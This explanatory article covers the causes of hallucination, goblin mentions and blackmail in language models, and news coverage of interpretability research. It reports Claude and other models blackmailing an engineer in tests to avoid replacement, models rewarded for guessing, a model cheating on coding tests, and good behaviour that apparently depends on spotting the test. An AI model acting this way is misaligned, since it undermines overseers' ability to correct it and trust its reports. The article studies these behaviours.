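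Suppose a model is 10 per cent sure of an answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs nothing, guessing is worth 0.1 points on average and silence is worth 0. The model should guess, however unsure it is. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess is worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points, and silence is better. For a model with confidence p, guessing is worth

p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

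which is above zero only if p is more than 0.75. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only above confidence t. (The paper lists 2 as the penalty for a 75 per cent threshold, but this must be a slip, because its own formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to use penalties like this and to state the threshold in the instructions. Some school exams have long worked in a similar way.

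Subtracting one point for each made-up answer would have reversed the ranking of o1 and o3 on both tests. Counting only right answers, o3 leads by 59 points to 47 per 100 questions on PersonQA and by 49 to 47 on SimpleQA, so a company that scored them this way would have seen o3 as an improvement. With the penalty, o1 leads by 31 to 26 on PersonQA and by 3 to −2 on SimpleQA.

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52 per cent of the questions, got 22 per cent right and got 26 per cent wrong. The older one, o4-mini, declined 1 per cent, got 24 per cent right and got 75 per cent wrong. So a developer can get rid of most of these errors while losing few right answers, although the post doesn't say what OpenAI changed to do it.

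### What this leaves unexplained about o3

In the same post, OpenAI denied that hallucinations are "a mysterious glitch". That is fair for hallucinations in general, but the April headlines were about an increase. Right-or-wrong scoring was already the norm for public tests when OpenAI trained o1, so it can't by itself explain why o3 guessed more. The paper's main text doesn't analyse the difference between the two models.

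In April, TechSpot had written that the reasons were unclear "even to OpenAI's own researchers", but it also quoted a hypothesis from Neil Chowdhury of the nonprofit lab Transluce, a former OpenAI employee. He thought the reinforcement learning used for models like o3 might amplify problems that later training usually reduces. This would fit well with the paper. If OpenAI rewarded o3 for right answers and gave it nothing for admitting ignorance, o3 would have learned to guess for the reason in the worked example. But the system card's description of the training doesn't cover how OpenAI scored an "I don't know". To find out whether the scoring made o3 guess more, OpenAI would have to train two versions of the model with different scoring and compare them.

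PC Gamer also quoted an OpenAI spokesperson, Gaby Raila, who denied that reasoning models are inherently more prone to hallucinate. The later results support her claim, since gpt-5-thinking-mini is also a reasoning model.

"Nobody understands why" was therefore roughly right about the increase, at least as far as the public evidence went. The Axios version was about models making things up in general, which already had a partial explanation. A year and a half before the column, Kalai and Santosh Vempala had published *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an early form of the argument about birthdays.

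### The blackmail test

In the test that Axios described, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

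Claude often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. It did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared Claude's values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values. Earlier Claude models also resorted to blackmail, but less often.

The testers had left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. According to the system card, it strongly preferred ethical methods when it had them, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. It also nearly always described its actions openly, and Anthropic saw no sign of the behaviour in ordinary use.

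The following month Anthropic ran similar tests on 16 models from several companies. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported for Fortune that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Nolan called 79 per cent the lowest rate, but it was probably the lowest only among the five models Fortune named, since VentureBeat reported rates as low as 65 per cent. The researchers acknowledged that they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and that a model in real use would usually have other options.

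These details explain much of why the model resorted to blackmail in the test. It had a goal, a threat to that goal and one way to remove the threat, and it wrote out its reasoning. But plenty of people in the same position would have accepted being replaced, so the details don't explain why safety training hadn't stopped the model, and Anthropic couldn't explain that in 2025.

The same system card did partly explain another alarming result. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 would help plan terrorist attacks if instructed to. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had accidentally left a dataset out of training, and that the problem largely went away once the company restored it.

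### How Anthropic looked for the cause

Anthropic published its explanation, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), in May 2026. The researchers had started with three hypotheses. The training meant to make Claude well behaved might have accidentally rewarded this behaviour. Other training, such as training to improve its abilities, might have caused the behaviour as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pre-training when it faced an unfamiliar situation.

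Anthropic's researchers now think a gap in Claude 4's safety training was largely responsible for the blackmail. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail test the model worked on its own and used tools such as email. It may have treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI and continued it the way such stories often go.

Several experiments support this. In a related test that gave the model a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario called the AI by a name other than Claude. One would expect this result if the safety training had mostly shaped a character named Claude.

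The team also trained a model on made-up stories in which an AI follows Anthropic's principles. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the model misbehaved less in the tests. In a larger version of the experiment, with more stories and with documents about Claude's principles, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a small-scale run of post-training on a smaller model, done to test whether the later stages of training were the source of the behaviour. The rate of bad behaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, so this training seems to have neither caused the problem nor fixed it. The run focused on safety data, so it is good evidence against the first hypothesis but weaker evidence against the second, which was about other kinds of training.

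To fix the problem, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well, but this reduced bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, averaged over three tests. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. The researchers got the same improvement from a much smaller dataset in which the AI faces no temptation and just gives a user careful advice about an ethical problem. They concluded that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour works better than only showing it good behaviour.

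Anthropic's summary on X was simpler. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quoted the company as saying it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues showed that adding good stories helps, but that doesn't show that bad stories did the harm. A more direct test would be to pre-train a model without the evil-AI stories and see whether it still blackmails anyone, though that would be expensive.

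There is some other evidence for the idea. The 2025 system card says that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes took on the role of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own published research, probably because transcripts of those experiments were in its training data. So Anthropic already knew that a model could pick up a bad character from text about AI. The theory would also explain why models from rival companies behaved so similarly, since they all learn from much the same internet. But the study also gave every model the same forced choice, which could account for some of the similarity.

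According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero for blackmail on this test. The result is less impressive for Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic had trained it on very similar scenarios. Later models' training data may have included descriptions of the test, which had been public since 2025. The researchers avoided this problem in their experiments by using models whose pre-training came before the study. They wrote that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tested.

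### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI more thoroughly traced a sillier habit its models had picked up, mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. In April 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had instructed the model in Codex, its coding tool, not to talk about them unless they were clearly relevant. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* then covered the official explanation.

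That explanation, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), says that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. The investigators got their first real clue from GPT-5.4. The "Nerdy" personality, which ChatGPT users could select, produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin". Its rate per response was nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

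They then compared pairs of answers to the same task, with and without the creatures. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked, the reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give the goblin version a higher score, so OpenAI had been rewarding mentions of goblins without realising it.

This didn't explain why goblins also turned up for users who had never chosen Nerdy. The investigators found that, during training, mentions had increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The likely cause was a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more common, some of the model's answers went into the training data for later stages, and the model learned the habit again from those answers. A search of GPT-5.5's training data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though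 most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so Codex needed its instruction.

This is stronger evidence than either company had for the other two behaviours. OpenAI could see that the reward gave higher scores to the words in question, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped after the company withdrew the personality. This behaviour was also easier to investigate because goblin mentions are easy to count. It is much harder to search billions of words of training data for whatever makes a model willing to blackmail someone. In all three cases, though, researchers learned about the cause from scores, training data and experiments, without needing tools for looking inside the model.

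### Who reported the explanations

Some of the outlets that reported these unexplained behaviours also reported the explanations. Futurism covered the rise in made-up answers in April 2025, and in September it quoted OpenAI's "straightforward fix", penalties for confident errors. Other sites had picked up TechCrunch's April story on o3, and TechCrunch covered the paper within two days in *Are bad incentives to blame for AI hallucinations?* (Ha, 2025). The goblin explanation came so soon after Wired's report that Futurism covered both in one article.

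Anthropic took a year to offer an explanation for the blackmail, and several outlets made it sound more final than it was. Heise's *Anthropic finds answer* was more cautious in its text than in its title, reporting that the company "now claims to have found an explanation". The Next Web (2026) reported Anthropic's claim to have eliminated the behaviour from its released models. Gulf News and Heise both quoted the X post about evil AI, the part of the theory that Anthropic had tested least directly.

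The online versions of PC Gamer's article on hallucination and the 2025 Axios column have no note about the later research, so anyone who finds them through a search will still read that nobody knows why the models behave this way.

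## News coverage of research into how models work, 2024 to 2026

Researchers explained the blackmail and the goblins without looking inside a model. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model mean, and they got considerably better at it between 2024 and 2026. News coverage of their work could easily mislead by treating a partial result as a full explanation, or by repeating that nobody understands AI and leaving the result out.

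### Why single neurons were hard to read

The obvious way to study a network is to collect the inputs that activate a single neuron. This worked for some neurons in image networks, such as one for cars, but much less well in language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected 50 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

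The usual explanation is superposition, in which each concept has its own combination of neurons, so a single neuron seems to represent many concepts. In October 2026 other researchers claimed that individual neurons had been interpretable all along, but by then most of the field had spent years looking for the combinations instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first one's activity as a sum of a few features. Suppose again that a model with two neurons activates the first for cats, the second for bridges and both for jazz. If both neurons output 1, the text could be about jazz, or about cats and bridges at once. The autoencoder learns a direction for each concept, and its training minimises

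squared error + λ × total strength of the active features

The error is the difference between the original activity and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and λ sets the size of the penalty for using features. The cat and bridge features together can reproduce the activity with a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. The jazz feature can reproduce it alone with a strength of about 1.41, the length of the diagonal of a square with sides of 1. Jazz has the smaller penalty, so the autoencoder would represent a story about a cat on a bridge as jazz. The method still works well if such overlaps are rare.

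Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the autoencoder should find. They name each feature afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, often with help from another AI model.

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the activity halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token of text. For 82 per cent of the features the team checked, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3, so most of these features did not simply duplicate individual neurons.

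The method also left up to 35 per cent of the variation in the activity unexplained. In the largest autoencoder, 65 per cent of the features were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 12 million features were not dead, so Amodei's figure of more than 30 million must have included the dead ones. If he was right that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, the autoencoder had found about 1 per cent of that number.

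### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One feature responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest natural value, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public chat with a version of Claude altered in this way.

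A less famous feature, for errors in computer code, is better evidence. It responded to the misspelling "rihgt" in a program but not in an English sentence, and it also responded to division by zero. When the researchers increased its activation, the model invented an error message for a correct program. When they decreased it on a broken program, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the bug. Another feature represented addition, and increasing its activation made the model report that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3. In each case the researchers had guessed what the feature meant from the text that activated it, and the effects of changing it matched that guess.

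Feature names can still mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes posted soon afterwards, objected that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had named the feature after its strongest responses and acknowledged that it responded weakly to other landmarks. They had already argued that the strongest activity has the most influence on what the model does. That is a reasonable defence of using the feature to steer the model, but it is less help to someone who wants to use a feature as an alarm, because weak responses would produce many false alarms.

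An alarm for deception could also miss cases without anyone knowing how often. The team could show that when a feature responded strongly, the concept it was named for was present, but found it much harder to measure how often the feature failed to respond when it should have. They found features related to deception and power-seeking, but warned readers not to infer much from them, since a model can represent the idea of lying without lying. They also wrote that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to test whether features faithfully captured the model's computations.

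### From features to circuits

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model gets from one active feature to the next, which a list of those features doesn't show. It had applied the method to a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers begin by building a replacement model, which *WASD* (2026), a paper on a related technique, describes as an interpretable approximation of the original. Components called transcoders replace some of the original's parts. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a model's activity, while a transcoder is trained to imitate what one part of the model does with its input. A transcoder's features therefore both describe the model's calculation and serve as steps in it.

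The researchers then run a single prompt through the copy and freeze everything that would complicate the arithmetic, including the attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. Each feature then affects later ones by simple multiplication. If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and its link to "Austin" is 0.5, it contributes 1 to "Austin", and contributions from other features are added to that. The result is an attribution graph, a map with features as points and contributions as arrows. The researchers delete the negligible arrows, and people interpret and group the remaining features. To test the map, the researchers change a feature in the original model and see whether the answer changes as they would expect from the map.

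Each map covers only one prompt. It also can't show why the model drew on some words more than others, because the researchers freeze the attention patterns.

### A rhyme and a sum

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's public account of the work, includes a couplet by Claude whose first line ends with "grab it" and second with "rabbit". The researchers found a "rabbit" feature active before the second line began, though they had expected the model to write the line word by word and find a rhyme at the end. When they suppressed the feature, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", Claude wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which didn't rhyme. So the model had picked the last word early and written towards it, even though it produces one word at a time.

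The other example was a sum, 36 + 59. One path in the model estimated the total as about 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. When someone asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Anthropic suggested that the model had learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing it.

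This is a good reason not to ask a chatbot how it works, which Axios did a few months later. Claude's explanation was fluent and led to the right answer, and only the map of its features showed that the explanation was wrong.

The researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples came from those successes. Even in those cases, the maps captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the map for a prompt of a few dozen words.

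Fortune covered the work the same day in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* (Kahn, 2025), reporting that the researchers described it as a fundamental breakthrough. Anthropic wrote in its post that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Both descriptions were fair, since nobody had previously traced a commercial model's steps in such detail and most of the steps remained untraced. But someone who read only the first would have formed a very different idea of the field from someone who read only the second.

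### Tools for other people to use

Outsiders could not check much of this. Claude's weights are secret, and Templeton and colleagues had withheld the size of the model and left the units off some of their charts. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a free collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. Anyone can download the models' weights. A university researcher can use the collection to look for features without paying to train an autoencoder, and other researchers can check the result on the same model. To explain the models, researchers still have to work out what the features do.

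In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activity into ordinary sentences. The system has to reconstruct the original activity from those sentences alone, so a description that leaves out too much will produce a poor reconstruction. Machine Herald's *Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders Turn Claude's Internal Activations Into Readable Text* (2026) carries a credit to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Claude apparently wrote the article. Its headline used the phrase "hidden reasoning patterns". Anthropic's researchers later warned that methods of this kind can produce descriptions with no basis in the model's activity.

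### The workspace paper

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, describes a way to list words that a model is in a position to use, whether or not it writes them.

For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activity would affect the chance of the model producing each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts, to remove anything peculiar to one context. To read a layer, they calculate

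softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where h is the layer's activity and J is the table of average effects. W is the model's own final step, which gives every word a score. The other two operations rescale the numbers and turn the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table like J, and they call the patterns it picks out the J-space.

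A word on the list might only reflect a decision made elsewhere in the model. To rule this out, the researchers replaced one word's pattern with another's and checked whether the answer changed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives these examples:

| Task | Pattern swapped | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the sport it had silently picked | Soccer → rugby | Soccer | Rugby |
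| How many legs has the animal that spins webs? | Spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
| Name the capital of France | France → China | Paris | Beijing |
| Name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish → French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish → French | Spanish | Spanish |

The France swap also changed the model's answers about the country's language, continent and currency. If the model had kept a separate record of the country for each kind of question, the same edit would have changed at most one answer. The researchers compared this with global workspace theory, an account of the human brain in which many specialised systems share information through one small channel.

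In the last row of the table, the model continued in fluent Spanish because that skill doesn't depend on the J-space. When the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its score on problems with several steps fell almost to zero. The J-space contains only a few dozen concepts at any moment and makes up under 10 per cent of the model's internal activity. So the lens shows some of the most interesting processing, but most of the activity is outside its view.

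Anthropic also returned to the blackmail test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never threatened anyone in it, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes resorted to blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising the test, which casts some doubt on the perfect scores of later Claude models. The previous explanations of the blackmail, based on training data and behaviour, could not have revealed this.

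The researchers also used their theory to change a model's behaviour. They argued that if a model reasons with words it could say, then training it to say different things when asked to reflect should change how it acts when nobody asks. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on what it would write if someone interrupted a task and asked about its principles. In one test, Haiku had to summarise progress after an earlier agent had faked a software bug. Training reduced the average dishonesty score on this test from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" were more active in the J-space. When the researchers blocked these patterns, the score rose to 0.22.

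The results were less clear-cut on another test, which measured whether the model would follow secret instructions to mislead users. Training cut the score from 0.38 to 0.05, but blocking the patterns raised it only to 0.23, so some of the improvement came from something else. Even so, the researchers had predicted an unusual way to change the model and could identify much of the reason it worked, which is more than they could have done by trial and error.

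### Consciousness in the headlines

The headlines about this paper were different because global workspace theory is a theory of consciousness. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face's website, began by asking whether Anthropic had read Claude's thoughts "Again?" and noted that this time the headlines said the company had found consciousness. Anthropic had said that its experiments don't show that Claude can have experiences. It claimed that Claude has a form of access, meaning that it can report some information and use it in reasoning. But the company's own post also suggested consciousness by referring throughout to Claude's "thoughts" and "mind".

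Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists whom Anthropic invited to comment, called the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They helped develop the theory that the finding appears to support, and they discussed the paper with one of its researchers while the team was revising it, partly in response to their questions. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, provided more useful evidence for judging whether the result is right. According to the commentaries Anthropic published, he independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

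### How far the methods can go

The workspace paper lists many limitations. The lens can show only concepts that have their own single token, so "prompt injection", an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads, appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and some lists from other layers contain words the researchers can't make sense of. The researchers also don't know how information gets into the J-space.

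The researchers also declined to say that monitoring the J-space would be enough to keep a model safe. If a model can write Spanish without using the J-space, it might also carry out a harmful habit without using it, provided training had reinforced the habit enough. Deception would be easier to spot when it required planning than when it had become routine.

Other researchers doubt the approach for more general reasons. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025), with contributors from Harvard, MIT and several AI companies, lists many problems the field has not solved. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), researchers were still trying new versions of sparse autoencoders and asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. A method that worked on a quarter of short prompts in March 2025 would have to improve a great deal to meet Anthropic's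 2027 goal of reliably detecting most problems in models.

### What readers learned

Quanta Magazine's April 2025 article, *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, gave a good short account of what researchers have learned as well as what remains difficult, despite its title. It explained that researchers had found where a model stores certain facts by copying activity from its response to one prompt into its response to another. It also reported that even when researchers have strong evidence that a fact is stored in one part of a model, they can sometimes change the model's knowledge of that fact by altering a different part.

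The same article described models that use different procedures for nearly identical tasks, for no obvious reason, and models in which several groups of components do the same job. Sometimes when researchers switch off one part, others take over its work. These puzzles help explain why the field is difficult, unlike a statement that nobody understands AI. Quanta also quoted Wattenberg as saying that researchers were "well ahead of where we were five years ago". It didn't give a figure for how much they could explain, although Anthropic had published its estimate of a quarter the month before.

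Radiolab's *The Alien in the Room* (2025) was better on how networks learn than on what researchers have found inside them. Its reporter, Simon Adler, described a network of light bulbs that learns to recognise a circle in a picture of 100 pixels. The wires between the bulbs stand for weights, and training adjusts them until the last bulb lights up for circles. Adler then said that "we actually don't know" what clues the ten bulbs in the middle pick up, and that this is what people mean by a black box.

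That is a poor example of the problem, because a person could probably understand this network. Each middle bulb has 100 wires from the picture, so a researcher could draw their strengths as a ten-by-ten image and see which parts of the circle the bulb responds to. Networks with billions of weights and many layers are much harder to understand. Adler also said that training finds a set of wire strengths for each example and averages those sets. In fact, training normally averages the adjustments computed from different examples and applies the result to one shared set of weights. A guest mentioned progress in translating the mathematics "into something that humans understand", but the explanation of the black box included no features or circuits. Still, the explanation led Adler's co-host, Latif Nasser, to describe what he saw inside the technology as "less like something spooky".

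In January 2026 MIT Technology Review named mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, one of its ten breakthrough technologies of the year. Knowledge Atlas' *MIT Technology Review*, a set of reader's notes on the item, covers both the advances and the disagreement about them. Some researchers argue that language models are too complex ever to understand fully, while a combination of tools could gradually reveal more. The item also described how OpenAI discovered from a model's written reasoning, not its internal computations, that the model was cheating on coding tests.

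The magazine also ran a feature that month on researchers who study language models as if they were living things. TechSpot, reporting on the feature, said the models are so large and complex that their own builders "no longer fully understand" them. The word "fully" is accurate, but "no longer" suggests that developers once did understand them. Researchers couldn't explain the much smaller language models of a few years earlier either, and their tools had improved by 2026.

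In February 2026, The New Yorker ran the headline *What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either*. What Claude is is a bigger question than how it works, because a researcher could trace every step of Claude's computation and still not know whether to call Claude a mind, a character or a tool. But someone who saw only the headline could easily take it as another claim that even a model's creators don't understand it, when by then Anthropic could explain some of Claude's behavior, such as how it had planned a rhyme.

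Of these, Quanta and MIT Technology Review most clearly reported both what researchers had found and that much remained unexplained. Quanta's examples were more useful because they showed the remaining difficulties. Reporting that the best method gave a satisfying answer for about one short prompt in four would also have shown the scale of the problem.

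## The October 2026 claim that neural networks are readable

Interpretability researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed single neurons were too tangled to read. Nick Cammarata helped establish that belief while at OpenAI, and later moved to Goodfire, an interpretability startup. On 15 October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and most of the field had been wrong. He called the 26,000-word essay informal and "a working hypothesis". Within a week, a Chinese headline said that 99 per cent of neurons were clear, and a critic put researchers' understanding of the best models at less than 0.01 per cent.

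### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous tangled neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* gave the usual reading, that "as far as anyone can tell" the neuron isn't responding to something cats and cars share. Superposition would explain this, since a network with too few neurons could use one neuron for unrelated things. If so, many other groupings would have worked almost as well, and a researcher would learn almost nothing from knowing which things share a neuron.

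Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of MIT Technology Review's report, which included an interview with him about the essay. AISafety.info also lists cat legs among the neuron's triggers, so a full account would have to cover those too.

He withdrew another piece of evidence. In 2019 he and a colleague, Chris Olah, had found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car in an out-of-the-way combination for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads it. It was the only such circuit they published, and he has never seen or heard of another. That is thin support for a theory that shaped years of research, but the theory didn't rest on image networks alone.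 Templeton and colleagues had also found tangled neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had looked the least readable, with almost no readable neurons. Cammarata blames the network's design, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made them look messier than they were. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to the design, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were "easily interpretable".

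He then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes tangles, the smallest versions should have been the most tangled, but he found every size readable. When neurons were scarce, a single neuron covered cars in general, and when there were more, separate neurons covered different kinds of car. This is some of the best evidence in the essay because superposition predicts a different result. But it comes from one family of image networks, and a chatbot has far more to store.

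Cammarata's main idea about language models is that their neurons grow, a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron would seem to have two unrelated triggers to anyone who hadn't watched one lead to the other during training. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, followed the least readable neurons he could find, and saw that they too were growing to detect neighbouring patterns.

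People are good at finding connections when they look for them. Cats and cars seemed unrelated for years until a V shape linked them, but a determined researcher could probably find a link between most pairs of things. A stricter test would be to write down what a neuron does and use that description to predict its behaviour on new text. Goodfire published such a test in November.

### From 1.7 per cent to 90

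Cammarata's most quoted figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model with public weights. He estimated that roughly 90 per cent of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and that 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reported similar results in models with up to trillions of weights.

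A pole is one sign of a neuron's output, positive or negative. Suppose a neuron's output is positive for text about Colorado and negative for text about tax law. Counting poles instead of whole neurons turns one neuron with two unrelated jobs into two poles with one job each. This is reasonable, since the two signs can have different effects on the rest of the model, but it makes the total look cleaner.

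Cammarata compared his 90 per cent with a 2023 figure of about 1.7 per cent from OpenAI's project to explain the neurons in GPT-2, a project he had started. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the count behind the earlier figure: of 307,000 neurons, only 5,203 had a short explanation that captured more than half of the variation in their activity. The two studies used different models, tools, units and tests. A neuron with one obvious main function could easily fail the 2023 test if its weaker activity was erratic. Neurons may well be much more readable than researchers thought in 2023, but the two percentages don't show by how much.

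In a long note, Cammarata acknowledged that the share of neurons with one job depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one views as "one thing". A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its other responses seemed unrelated because the tool looked only at earlier words and missed that the next word was "boat". Cammarata wrote that he didn't think a single score was very important, but that early reviewers "felt unanchored" when he took it out.

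### Other evidence about neurons

A team from Stanford University and the nonprofit lab Transluce had returned to neurons before Goodfire did. In January, their paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) compared neurons directly with the features found by sparse autoencoders. The team looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model has to prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun, "managers", is plural.

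To test a set of neurons, the researchers held all the others at their average activity and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. Then they did the reverse, holding only the chosen set at its average. Suppose the model normally prefers the right verb by 4 points, and by 0 when every neuron is held at its average. If 3.8 points remain when only the chosen set varies, that set accounts for 95 per cent of the preference. If only 0.2 points remain when the chosen set is held at its average, the other neurons account for very little.

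About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and about 100 were enough to control the behaviour. These sets were as small as those made of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured the features partly because researchers had measured each layer's output after the neurons' signals had mixed. Measuring each neuron's own activity made the sets about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap.

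Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's experiment on state capitals. They found small groups of neurons that represented steps such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them. This is good evidence that researchers can trace a model's steps through its own neurons, without training a second network that only approximates the first. The experiment doesn't show that 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, because a small group can control a behaviour even if some of its neurons also do other things.

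The test of descriptions came from Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in a newer Qwen model and describe each one in words. Given only the description, another model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. This was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, which will rarely mention anything close to a description such as "Colorado".

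In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which makes the model's predictions worse, and replaced its activity with activity simulated from its description. For strong activity, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that the researchers thought a simulation could repair. The descriptions therefore contain real information about what the neurons do but leave out a good deal. The researchers describe some neurons as "genuinely polysemantic", meaning that they have unrelated functions.

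Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activity they studied raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. That rise is small but not trivial. If training with ten times the computing cuts the loss by a tenth, as in the example of a scaling curve, a 2.9 per cent rise cancels the gain from nearly doubling the computing.

It was also a result for one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post by a group of researchers on the forum LessWrong, allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in 23 models and measured how many neurons each one needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has far more neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person trying to explain one word of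 the largest model's output would have about twenty times as many neurons to study as with the smallest.

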